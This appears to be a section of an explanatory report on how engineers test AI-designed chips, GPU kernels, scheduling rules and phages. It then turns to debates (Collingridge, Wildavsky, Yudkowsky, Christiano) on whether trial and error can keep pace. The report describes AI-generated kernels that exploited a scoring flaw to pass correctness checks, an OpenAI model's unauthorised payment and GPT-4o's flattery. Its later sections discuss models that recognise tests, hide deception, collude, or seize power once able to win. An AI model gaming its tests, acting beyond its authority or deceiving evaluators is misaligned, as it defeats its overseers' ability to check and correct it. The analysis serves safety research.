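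The team manufactured a handful of the designs, which performed much as predicted. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The system also produced faulty elements, according to SciTechDaily, so people still had to check its work. In later work by Sengupta's team, AI-generated layouts, once manufactured, matched and sometimes outperformed those of experienced engineers, Electronics For You reports.

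Even if the team made five chips and all five worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. This is not a serious problem for a manufacturer, which can measure one sample of a new design before making a million copies.

The measurements showed that the chips met the researchers' specifications. But a chip can also overheat, drift as it ages or interfere with nearby components. In a conventional layout, an engineer knows what each part does and therefore which parts to check for these problems. When the layout looks random, the engineer has to test the whole chip over a wide range of temperatures, voltages and frequencies, and is more likely to leave out a condition that matters.

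### Code that cheated on its test

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The system wrote kernels (programs that run on a GPU) for common machine-learning operations, tested them and developed new versions from the best. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard programming library, according to Import AI (2025).

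Some of these speed-ups were false. A Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some exploited a memory flaw in the scoring program to avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) records that Sakana had admitted the problem by 24 February.

KernelBench, the public set of 250 tasks that Sakana used, also had weaknesses of its own. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes several:

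- The benchmark ran the correct program just before the new kernel, so a kernel could potentially copy the answer instead of calculating it.
- Some tasks had the same answer for every test input. One subtracted 2 from each number and replaced negative results with zero. If the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero, and a kernel that ignores its input will pass.
- One kernel passed although its parallel threads were not properly coordinated and could read one another's results at the wrong time.

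Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports much smaller speed-ups than the company first announced. The system's average speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when the researchers removed the flawed tasks. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. The researchers then built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with varied inputs, and the best kernels there were still up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

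A small flaw in a test matters much more when a computer is searching for high scores. Suppose one kernel in 1,000 happens to exploit the flaw. An engineer who writes three kernels by hand will almost certainly not encounter it. A search that tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of producing at least one kernel that does, and will probably keep it, because a kernel that skips the work looks extremely fast. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Thompson's input-copying circuits had exploited his measuring equipment in the same way.

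One defence is to keep some tests out of the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of runs by AI coding systems, comparing the score each system was optimising with its performance on more realistic tasks it could not see. This would catch a kernel that works only on the visible tests. But a kernel that exploits a flaw in the scoring program would also pass hidden tests that use the same program, so the hidden tests must be scored differently.

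### Bugs that honest tests miss

Code can also be unsafe even if it passes its tests without exploiting any flaw in them. NVIDIA researchers developed a tool that uses AI to help prove whether kernels access memory correctly. In *KernelArmor*, Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026) applied it to 740 programs, most of them written by AI. They found potential bugs in 582 (79%), proved 84 safe under stated assumptions, and could not determine whether the other 74 were safe.

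More than half of the potential bugs were integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. One kernel multiplied two numbers that depended on the size of its input. If they were 65,536 and 32,768, the product would be 2,147,483,648, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold, and the program would access the wrong place in memory. Few users would supply an input that large, so the 79% figure overstates how many programs would fail in practice. But another kernel wrote outside its allotted memory when it received a batch of 257 items, which is not an unusual size.

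A set of 28 production-grade programs did much better, with 25 proved safe. Advanced programming techniques therefore don't make such bugs inevitable.

Chatterjee and colleagues also had an AI model speed up code for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task. When the model kept its fastest kernel that gave correct results, only 12 of the 77 final kernels passed the safety proof. None of the bugs found in the rest could occur at the input sizes used in the tests, so more testing at those sizes would not have found them. In a second set of runs, the model could keep only kernels that passed the proof, and it received the tool's explanation of why others had failed. All 77 kernels passed, and on average they kept 99% of the speed.

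### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

Google's AlphaEvolve also searches for better programs, and one of its results has run in the company's data centres for years. It is a rule that helps Borg, Google's scheduling system, decide which machine should run each job. A machine with idle processors but no free memory cannot accept more work, so poor choices strand capacity. The rule gives every suitable machine a score:

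score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets the job.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 10 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The job goes to machine A. Machine B would have had 18 processors left but only 2 GB of memory, so most of those processors would probably have stayed idle.

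Google tested the rule in a simulator built from records of real workloads, including recent ones that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search. It then deployed the rule across its data centres, and the measured results agreed with the simulation. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The company regards readable code as an advantage because engineers can understand it, predict its behaviour and correct it.

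The rule could also do little harm. It ranks only machines that Borg has already found can run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but cannot send a job to a machine without room for it. Engineers could also restore the old rule if something went wrong. The rule considers only processors and memory, so other parts of the system must handle problems such as overloaded network links.

Some of AlphaEvolve's later work is harder to reverse. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can't remove a circuit from a finished chip, but they can check a strange design thoroughly before manufacturing it, because they can define exactly what a digital arithmetic circuit should output for every input.

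### Viruses based on a familiar template

King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their Evo models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The goal was to make phages that could infect *E. coli*, and 16 of the designs worked. Accounts give the total number of designs as either 285 or 302, so the success rate was between 5% and 6%. The researchers released the work as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Science* in August 2026.

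Some of the working phages differed considerably from known ones. *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* reports that several were fitter than natural phages, and that one used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the template's.

The researchers limited the danger before they built anything. Their template was ΦX174, a virus that infects *E. coli* and is harmless to people. Other scientists had studied it for decades, sequenced its whole genome and built it from scratch. The team left viruses that infect humans out of the models' training data and kept the phages in a contained laboratory.

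These precautions were voluntary, and critics called for more oversight mainly because they objected to leaving safety decisions to each research team. Another group could start from a different template or train a model on different data. Supporters can point out that phages may treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but that benefit would not address the critics' objection.

Unlike a trial of a circuit or a kernel, a successful trial of a virus design produces something the laboratory has to contain, because the designs that pass are the ones that can multiply. Most of the designs failed, and a virus that cannot reproduce is harmless.

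Researchers who want to use such phages as medicine can check for known hazards. *Combating antimicrobial resistance through multimodal data via artificial intelligence* recommends screening candidate genomes for genes that produce toxins, make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or let a phage lie dormant inside its host. Doctors would also need to know how bacteria and patients' immune systems respond over time. Even if none of the 16 working phages had a particular harmful trait, up to about 17% of similar working designs could have it.

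### What simulation leaves out

Engineers can simulate an artifact to avoid a risky trial, but a simulation can reveal only hazards that arise from what its model includes. A simulator of ideal logic gates would have left out any electromagnetic coupling between Thompson's cells. Evolution in that simulator could not have produced his circuit, and testing the finished circuit there would have given the wrong result.

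Searching through many candidates in a simulation also tends to select designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose 4,000 designs are equally good, but the simulator's estimate for each contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The design with the highest estimate will look about 3.6 points better than it is, because its estimate has the largest positive error.

The Princeton chips had no serious problems of this kind. The physics of electromagnetic waves is well understood, so the simulated examples used to train the neural networks were probably accurate. Google reduced the risk by testing its rule on workloads it had not used in the search.

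Predictions were much less reliable for the phages. The Evo models proposed plausible genomes, but about 19 in 20 did not work, and the researchers could only find out which did by building them. If a model cannot reliably predict whether a virus will function, there is little reason to trust it to predict what that virus would do in an ecosystem.

### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover far more cases than testing. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A proof can show that the circuit is correct for every input, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

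Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its AI, Claude, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in work done with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

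One of these proofs concerns a library for RISC-V chips. It guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a strong result because it covers every such input, not just a sample. But the proof does not cover larger inputs, programs with several threads or faults in the chip itself, and it does not show that the library calculates the right answer.

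Whether a proof would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage depends on which property was proved. A proof that the sensor could never read past the end of a list would have ruled out the crash, but a proof that each rule file matched its written definition would not have.

Another risk is that a kernel can be dangerous even when its AI-written proof is correct. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tool, an AI model writes the conditions under which the kernel has to be safe, and another program checks the proof. The tool confirms that the model has not altered the kernel, but the model could still write conditions that are too narrow, such as a limit on input size that users will exceed. People therefore need to read the conditions, or check automatically that the surrounding software enforces them. The proofs also assume that outside libraries called by the kernel work correctly.

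A proof about a physical or biological artifact can apply only to a mathematical model of it, and that model can leave out the same things as a simulation. Proving a virus harmless would also require a complete definition of "harmless", which nobody can yet write down.

### Borrowing a hazard catalogue

An AI-designed artifact is rarely new in every respect, and engineers can often start from the known hazards of whatever it most resembles.

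| Artifact | Closest familiar design | Known hazards that still apply | What the old catalogue may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Ordinary logic circuits on the same chip | Heat, changes in supply voltage | Influence between unconnected cells |
| Princeton chips | Wireless chips designed by people | Overheating, ageing, interference | Which part of the layout is vulnerable |
| AI-written kernels | Kernels written by people | Overflow, misaligned memory access, clashes between threads | Code that works only under test |
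| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Earlier scheduling rules | Stranded capacity | Workloads unlike those in the records |
| AI-designed phages | ΦX174 and related phages | Toxins, antibiotic resistance, dormancy | Effects of new combinations of genes |

The kernels are the best evidence that borrowing works. Overflow and misaligned memory access, which programmers have known about for decades, accounted for 83.5% of the programs with potential bugs. AI-written code seems to fail largely in familiar ways, but the evidence is a little circular because the tool detects only known kinds of memory and thread errors.

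Thompson's circuit is the best evidence that a new design's overall resemblance to earlier ones is a poor guide to whether it shares their hazards. It ran on a standard chip and used the same cells as any other design, so by most measures it was close to conventional circuits. But the usual analysis of digital circuits assumes that cells affect each other only through their connections, and in his circuit they also affected each other in other ways. The old list of hazards is reliable only if the new design still satisfies the assumptions behind it, and a search that rewards only performance does not select for designs that satisfy them.

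The phages' resemblance to their template, ΦX174, is a good reason to expect that they infect bacteria and not people, because dependence on bacterial cells is basic to how ΦX174 works. It is a weaker reason to expect a new phage to spread or evolve just as ΦX174 does, since some of the designs were deliberately different and a few reproduced better.

Engineers can make borrowing safer by restricting the search. They could require a circuit to use a clock and communicate only through its wires, or require a program to be proven safe before the search can keep it. Such rules remove some of the advantages of a free search, and they might have ruled out Thompson's circuit. But the loss can be small. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiment, the worst-affected task lost only about 11% of its speed.

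## Whether trial and error can keep up with AI-designed technology

Restricting an AI's search protects only against hazards that engineers already know how to exclude. To find the others, they still depend on trials, but AI could produce new designs much faster than people can test them. Scholars debated the limits of trial and error long before AI designed anything, and much of the current dispute repeats their arguments.

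### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a problem now named after him. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, companies have built factories and customers depend on the product. General Electric could have changed its refrigerator compressor cheaply before production began, but it learned of the fault only after customers had the refrigerators.

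Collingridge thought some control over technology was possible. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. A country with many small power stations can change course more easily than one with a few huge ones, although the huge ones may produce cheaper electricity. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred the option with lower fixed costs, because its owners would lose less if it turned out to be a mistake. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence.

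*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of later experience and finds it too pessimistic. Rich countries have controlled many new technologies fairly well when the harm came about in a familiar way. For example, when a new factory process releases a well-known pollutant, regulators already understand how it spreads. These countries had much more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer.

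For AI-designed products, an unfamiliar design may matter less than an unfamiliar way of causing harm. By this standard, AI-written programs for graphics processors are less worrying than Thompson's evolved circuit, because they mostly fail in familiar ways.

The same article counts nuclear power as a success, because operators built in so many backups that they did not need to calculate the risk precisely. Downer would object that the record is too short to show this, and the article concedes that a few decades may not be enough. The article also finds that risky scientific research has been fairly easy to control, partly because public agencies fund much of it and can impose a moratorium. This finding is less encouraging for AI, since private companies develop the strongest models.

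### Wildavsky, Morone and Woodhouse

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error more strongly. Shortly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied in a letter titled *Trial Without Error* that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He later used "trial without error" as his name for the demand that nobody introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that a society is usually safer if it learns from errors and recovers than if it tries to prevent them all.

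Wildavsky argued that small trials reveal dangers nobody predicted, and that banning them also blocks technologies that would have made people safer. If regulators had kept driverless cars off the road until someone proved them safe, there would be no record of their lower injury rate. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. His advice therefore works only if people can tell beforehand which errors will stay small. Castle Bravo and gene drives show that the effects of a single trial can be large or permanent.

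*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) identifies four features that make plain trial and error unsuitable: a trial may expose a whole population, the damage may be irreversible, the evidence may take decades to appear, and there may be more hazards than anyone can monitor. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals, and researchers had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them to see whether they cause cancer.

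From five histories of American regulation, they drew a set of strategies:

- Protect against the worst outcomes first, through bans, containment or measures that limit the damage.
- Err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain.
- Test for the hazard under controlled conditions instead of waiting for it to appear.
- Decide which risks to study first, since nobody can study them all.
- Prepare to learn from mistakes, and tighten or relax the precautions as evidence comes in.

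The regulation of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, came closest to their ideal. In the 1970s regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest in proportion to their danger. Researchers then tested worst cases in secure laboratories, and regulators gradually relaxed the rules as the results proved reassuring. Nobody could do the same for nuclear reactors. A meltdown can follow many courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns would have left most of them untested.

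Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that luck was one possible reason why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Their history of the ozone layer shows how the last strategy can go wrong. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators partly because the estimated risk seemed to be falling. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted. It is riskier to relax a precaution because of a reassuring model than because a good trial found no harm.

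Prototypes, field tests and staged deployment apply fairly directly to a chip, chemical or virus that an AI has designed. They are harder to apply to the AI itself, because it can act on its own, may recognise a test, and soon has a more capable successor. People should judge the product and the AI separately, because a harmless AI can design a dangerous virus and a dangerous AI could produce excellent chips for years.

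### High stakes and the first irretrievable failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly concerned with the AI system itself. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at building a superintelligence, an AI vastly smarter than people, because a bad enough failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. He agrees that developers learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough.

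NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in 1976. Since no technician could visit it, its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. On 11 November 1982, NASA sent an update to help the ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not send a correction. A faulty update to an AI system could similarly disable the monitoring or shutdown controls that its developers would need to undo the update.

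NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. Propellant vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the propulsion system came back into use. NASA had test chambers on Earth, experience from earlier probes and an excellent understanding of the physics, but its ground tests did not reproduce months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

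Yudkowsky's argument about AI has four steps:

1. Developers can safely experiment only on an AI that could not kill everyone if something went wrong.
2. A superintelligence could kill everyone.
3. Whatever keeps the weaker AI safe must therefore still work on the stronger one, although a great deal has changed. In particular, an AI that reasons well will know whether it could defeat its developers.
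4. If the method fails at that point, nobody gets to repair it.

He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The small sum makes the test safe, but it also gives the person no reason to steal, so the test doesn't show what they would do with a billion.

The spacecraft examples are weaker than the argument they are meant to support. Both were chosen because they failed, and Viking 1 was mostly a success. It landed on the first attempt and operated on the surface for more than six years, when NASA had planned for 90 days. Yudkowsky also uses the fall of France in 1940, when the Maginot Line failed and the country had no second chance. One reader replied that Germany's attack was also a single attempt, and it worked. Having only one attempt makes a failure more serious, but the chance of failure depends on how well people understand what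 they are doing. Yudkowsky answers that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes. This empirical premise is probably true of today's models.

### What carries over from weaker systems

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to separate the sound parts of this idea from the confusing ones. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first try that could be fatal, since the water might be poisoned, but it is no cause for alarm because poison is so unlikely. People sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try by practising where the stakes are lower, as they did with the moon landing. AI developers can likewise learn from failures that fall short of extinction, for instance by catching an AI trying to seize power. Carlsmith thinks the main question is whether they can learn enough from such practice.

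Carlsmith also asked whether the critical moment, when an AI could disempower humanity if it tried, has to come. Developers and governments might keep any single AI from reaching that position by spreading power widely and strengthening their defences. Groups of AIs are harder to guard against. If people rely on some AIs to restrain others, the AIs may be able to take over if they cooperate, or if many of them seek power at about the same time without agreeing to. Carlsmith thought this kind of critical moment would be difficult to avoid in an economy full of superhuman AIs.

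In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. He accepted that there would be a first critical try at alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers intend. But he rejected the claim, which he thought Yudkowsky often conflated with this one, that experiments beforehand can teach nothing about alignment. He argued that researchers can create small versions of the expected failures and see which remedies work. He also saw no reason to expect a drastic jump, because developers keep training their systems as ability gradually rises.

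But Christiano conceded that a company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, and that ordinary commercial failures will therefore not force it to solve the problem in time. A company whose AI behaves well only while it is weak may see only good results until it is too late, whereas an airline with a faulty aircraft soon finds out and loses passengers.

In 2026 several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that the two sides differ mainly over how much of what developers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. Sam Marks, a researcher who had criticised Yudkowsky's earlier writing, described AI development as a series of capability levels, each with some chance of irrecoverable disaster. That chance depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the next system is. Marks expects such preparation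 to reduce the overall risk substantially, and points out that the essay contains no argument about the size of the reduction.

To see why the amount matters, suppose a single leap to superintelligence would carry a 40% risk of disaster, and developers can divide that leap into ten equal steps.

| What the risk of a step depends on | Risk with one leap | Total risk with ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the step | 40% | 34% |
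| The square of its size | 40% | 4% |
| Whether it crosses one particular threshold | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, each step has a 4% risk, so the chance of at least one disaster in ten steps is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. In the second, a step one-tenth as large has a hundredth of the full step's risk, or 0.4%, and ten such steps add up to about 4%. Christiano's view is closest to the second row, and Yudkowsky's is closest to the last, where the threshold is the point at which an AI can expect to win a conflict with people. Taking smaller steps does not help there, because one of them still has to cross the threshold. The example leaves out anything developers learn along the way, which could lower the risk in every row.

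Researchers could gather evidence about which row is nearest the truth by predicting how each new model will behave, based on older ones, and counting how often they are right. The evidence so far is mixed. The unwanted actions of OpenAI's long-running model surprised the company, so what it had learned from earlier models did not fully apply, but it noticed them while it could still pause the model. Even a long run of correct predictions would not show which row is right, because none of the earlier models would have had a real chance of defeating people.

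### Whether people can check what an AI proposes

If AI designs the most important technologies, people might still be safe as long as they can check its work before using it. In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed they could not check the outputs that matter most, such as a plan to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argued that such a plan would be valuable because it used knowledge people lack, and that they could not foresee all its effects for the same reason. He compared this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

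Christiano called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a critic traces most of their disagreement with him to this assumption.

Christiano is right about many specification checks. A computer can check each step of a proof that took years to find, and a laboratory can measure a wireless chip whose layout nobody understands. The person in the thirteenth century could turn on the air conditioner and feel the cold air.

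But checking a technology's effects can take far longer than designing it. The human trials of rentosertib, Insilico's AI-designed drug, have already taken about three times as long as the design work and are not finished. And checking that a cooling system produced cold air could not have revealed that some refrigerants would damage the ozone layer.

How much easier it is to check a design than to produce one is therefore an empirical question, and the answer varies by field. Yudkowsky's claim is most convincing for a plan that people would have to carry out once, on a large scale, with no trial beforehand. It is much weaker for a product they can try on a few volunteers or in one factory, even if nobody understands how the product works. Christiano's general rule also comes mostly from work by people who were not trying to deceive those checking it.

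### If invention speeds up

Forecasters disagree about how much time people will have for such checks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI capable of speeding up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century of progress took ten years, the 25 years that people needed to gather persuasive evidence against DDT would span 250 years of progress at today's rate. AI might analyse the evidence faster, but researchers would still have to wait for birds to breed and tumours to grow.

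The speed at which people adopt a product matters even more than the speed of invention. If the number of users doubles every d years and a harm takes L years to appear, then by the time the earliest users show it, the number of users has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If a harm takes four years to appear, use will have grown 4-fold by then if it doubles every two years, and 256-fold if it doubles every six months.

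Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will stay slow where safety is critical. Even after someone invents a method, organisations have to change how they work, regulators ask for evidence, and early failures make users cautious. One of their examples is a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a prediction made after that was of little use.

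Medicine and transport mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor, as rentosertib's long trials and Waymo's gradual move onto freeways show. In consumer software, by contrast, ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in less than two and a half years, and many came to rely on it for personal advice, although no regulator had approved it for that purpose.

Adoption stays slow mainly where a regulator, an insurer or a wary customer can refuse a new technology. That gives little protection against one that a single group can release by itself, such as a gene drive, or against what an AI company does with a model internally.

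Both forecasts could be right. AI might invent a century's worth of chemicals while regulators kept approving them at today's pace. If inventors produced ten times as many candidates and the number of testers stayed the same, the testers would have to turn away nine in ten or spend a tenth as long on each. Companies and patients would press for shorter trials, as some already do. Measuring how long new products take to go from invention to wide use can test much of what each side predicts. But past adoption rates are only a rough guide to whether regulators would resist pressure to shorten trials, which is a political question.

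### Releasing early or waiting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the case for releasing AI systems early and improving them through use, which is close to Wildavsky's argument. A weak model fails in small ways, and its developer and the public can learn from each failure. If a company waits until its system is perfect, the public will first experience failure with a much more capable system.

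The case is strongest when the company can withdraw the model and uses the time before the next release to fix the problems it has found. It is weaker for a model that anyone can download and keep. Early releases also bring in money and attention, which may speed up the next model and leave less time to learn from the last one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to guarantee some of that time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

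A wait of that length would catch some faults but not others. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but OpenAI took more than two months to discover the unauthorised payment that one of its models made in June 2026, so a 60-day wait could have ended before the company knew about it. Even 90 days might be far too short if a strong model were hiding its aims, or if its advice did harm only slowly.

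The benefit also depends on what the model does during the wait. If it sits unused, it produces no service experience, so staff would have to give it many realistic tasks under close monitoring, with limited access to anything it could damage. Lawmakers could require the model to complete a set amount of monitored work without a serious incident before the wait ends. The company would then have a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents, which makes Amodei's outside evaluators more important.

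Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. A fixed wait may indeed hurt an established company less than it hurts a small rival, and it would not bind developers in other countries without an agreement. It would also apply only to the AI system, so a chemical or virus the system had already designed would still need its own trials.

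### When an artifact recognises the test

More time and more trials help only if a technology behaves in trials as it will in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. The software detected these conditions from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

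The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean enough to serve as an example for Europe. In 2013 the engineers put portable instruments in three cars, including two Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in a Californian laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit and the other about 5 to 20 times.

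Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulators repeated the tests and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 and later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the tests.

Ordinary tests are much better at finding accidental flaws than flaws hidden from testers. An accidental flaw doesn't depend on whether the product is being tested, so more tests make it more likely to appear. Volkswagen's cars broke the emissions limit on most ordinary drives but reliably met it in the standard laboratory test. By the rule of three, 3,000 passes in a row would have supported a claim that fewer than one laboratory test in 1,000 fails, but they would have been worthless as evidence of emissions on the road.

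Varying the tests works better than repeating them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a program can recognise any particular kind of test. If testers run one kind 1,000 times, their chance of catching the program is only 20%, because a program that recognises the first run will recognise the rest. If they run ten different kinds once each, and the program's ability to recognise each kind is independent of the others, their chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

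An artifact can have such a flaw even if no engineer was dishonest. Sakana AI's search kept programs that exploited the scoring system because they earned high scores. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, and a model trying to deceive its developers could behave well whenever it thought it was being tested, or hide a flaw in a chip or program it was designing. The chip or program would not have to recognise tests itself. The model would only have to know which tests the product would face and choose a flaw they would miss.

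Christiano thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, and Marks has argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. The Volkswagen case gives this some support, since the company's trick failed as soon as someone measured a car on the road. But people learn only about the deceptions that fail. If researchers find clumsy attempts in weak models and none in stronger ones, the stronger models may be more honest or better at hiding their deception, and the number of attempts found is not enough to tell which.

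Independent testers can correct much of this. They can choose the conditions at random, keep them secret from the maker, and measure the product in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. Designers can also withhold the signals that reveal a test. For example, an emissions computer that receives no data about the steering wheel cannot use that data to recognise a laboratory test. A formal proof, where one is possible, covers every permitted input, including any that the program treats as a sign of a test.

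Testing would still miss some flaws. A program might misbehave only when it receives a particular 64-bit code, which random tests would almost certainly never include. Testers may also not be fully independent. If a company uses one copy of an AI model to check another copy's designs, both may overlook the same flaw. Yudkowsky also argues that sufficiently capable AIs could cooperate against the people relying on them.

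The hardest flaw to find is one that appears only when misbehaviour would succeed. The West Virginia engineers could safely test the Volkswagens on real roads because a polluting car does little harm in a few extra miles. If an AI would turn against people only when it could win, the equivalent test would be to give it a real chance of winning. Developers can stage a false opportunity instead, but they learn little from good behaviour unless they know the AI believed the opportunity was real.
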